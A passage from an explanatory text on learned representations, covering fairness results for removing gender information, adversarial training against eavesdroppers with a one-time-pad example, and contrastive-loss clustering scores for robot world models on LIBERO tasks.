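| Always guessing the larger group | 67.5 | 75.2 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 88.2 | 84.2 |
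| Adversarial training | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| Upper bound | 77.6 | 84.2 |

Using the upper bound removed more information about gender without lowering accuracy on the financial task, but a classifier could still predict gender much more accurately than by always guessing the larger group.

In the robot example, the limit applies to the logs, but the policy may be unrelated to the task at test time. A correlation between a protected attribute and the outcome usually persists after training. When it does, predictions from a representation fully independent of the attribute remain less accurate, and whether to accept that loss is a question about fairness that can't be settled mathematically.

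Engineers use adversarial training in communication systems too. A transmitter learns to send a signal that lets the intended receiver do its task but keeps a simulated eavesdropper from recovering a private attribute. A real eavesdropper may be more capable. The limit applies to a receiver that has only the signal, but not to one that also knows N. If the signal is T XOR N, a receiver that knows N can recover T exactly, while an eavesdropper learns nothing about either bit alone. The one-time pad in cryptography works this way, with a secret random key as N.

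### Same-task pairs in robot models

Pairs from the same task remain in use in robotics. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REFACTOR-VLA*, trained a world model on demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They added an InfoNCE loss with task labels to the usual training. To test the result, they trained a small encoder to imitate the world model's features, grouped short fragments of the demonstrations into clusters and compared the clusters with the task labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement:

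| Set of tasks | No contrastive loss | Pairs from the same task | Pairs from the same episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 0.285 | 0.462 | 0.427 |
| Different arrangements | 0.475 | 0.867 | 0.811 |
| Different goals | 0.493 | 0.915 | 0.898 |
| Long tasks | 0.719 | 0.754 | 0.716 |

The last column comes from a version that trains the small encoder directly, without task labels, on pairs of fragments from one episode. This version did almost as well as the one trained on same-task pairs except on long tasks, where an episode includes phases before and after the robot grasps an object. Taking both fragments from the same quarter of an episode raised the score on long tasks to 0.761.

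These scores use the same task labels as the contrastive loss in the middle column, and they measure clustering, not whether a robot completes its task. They also can't show whether the encoder recognizes the task itself or something else the task's demonstrations share, such as the starting arrangement or the demonstrator's style. Shaik and Venkataraman could check for this by having several demonstrators perform every task, then testing the encoder on a demonstrator who was not in the training data.
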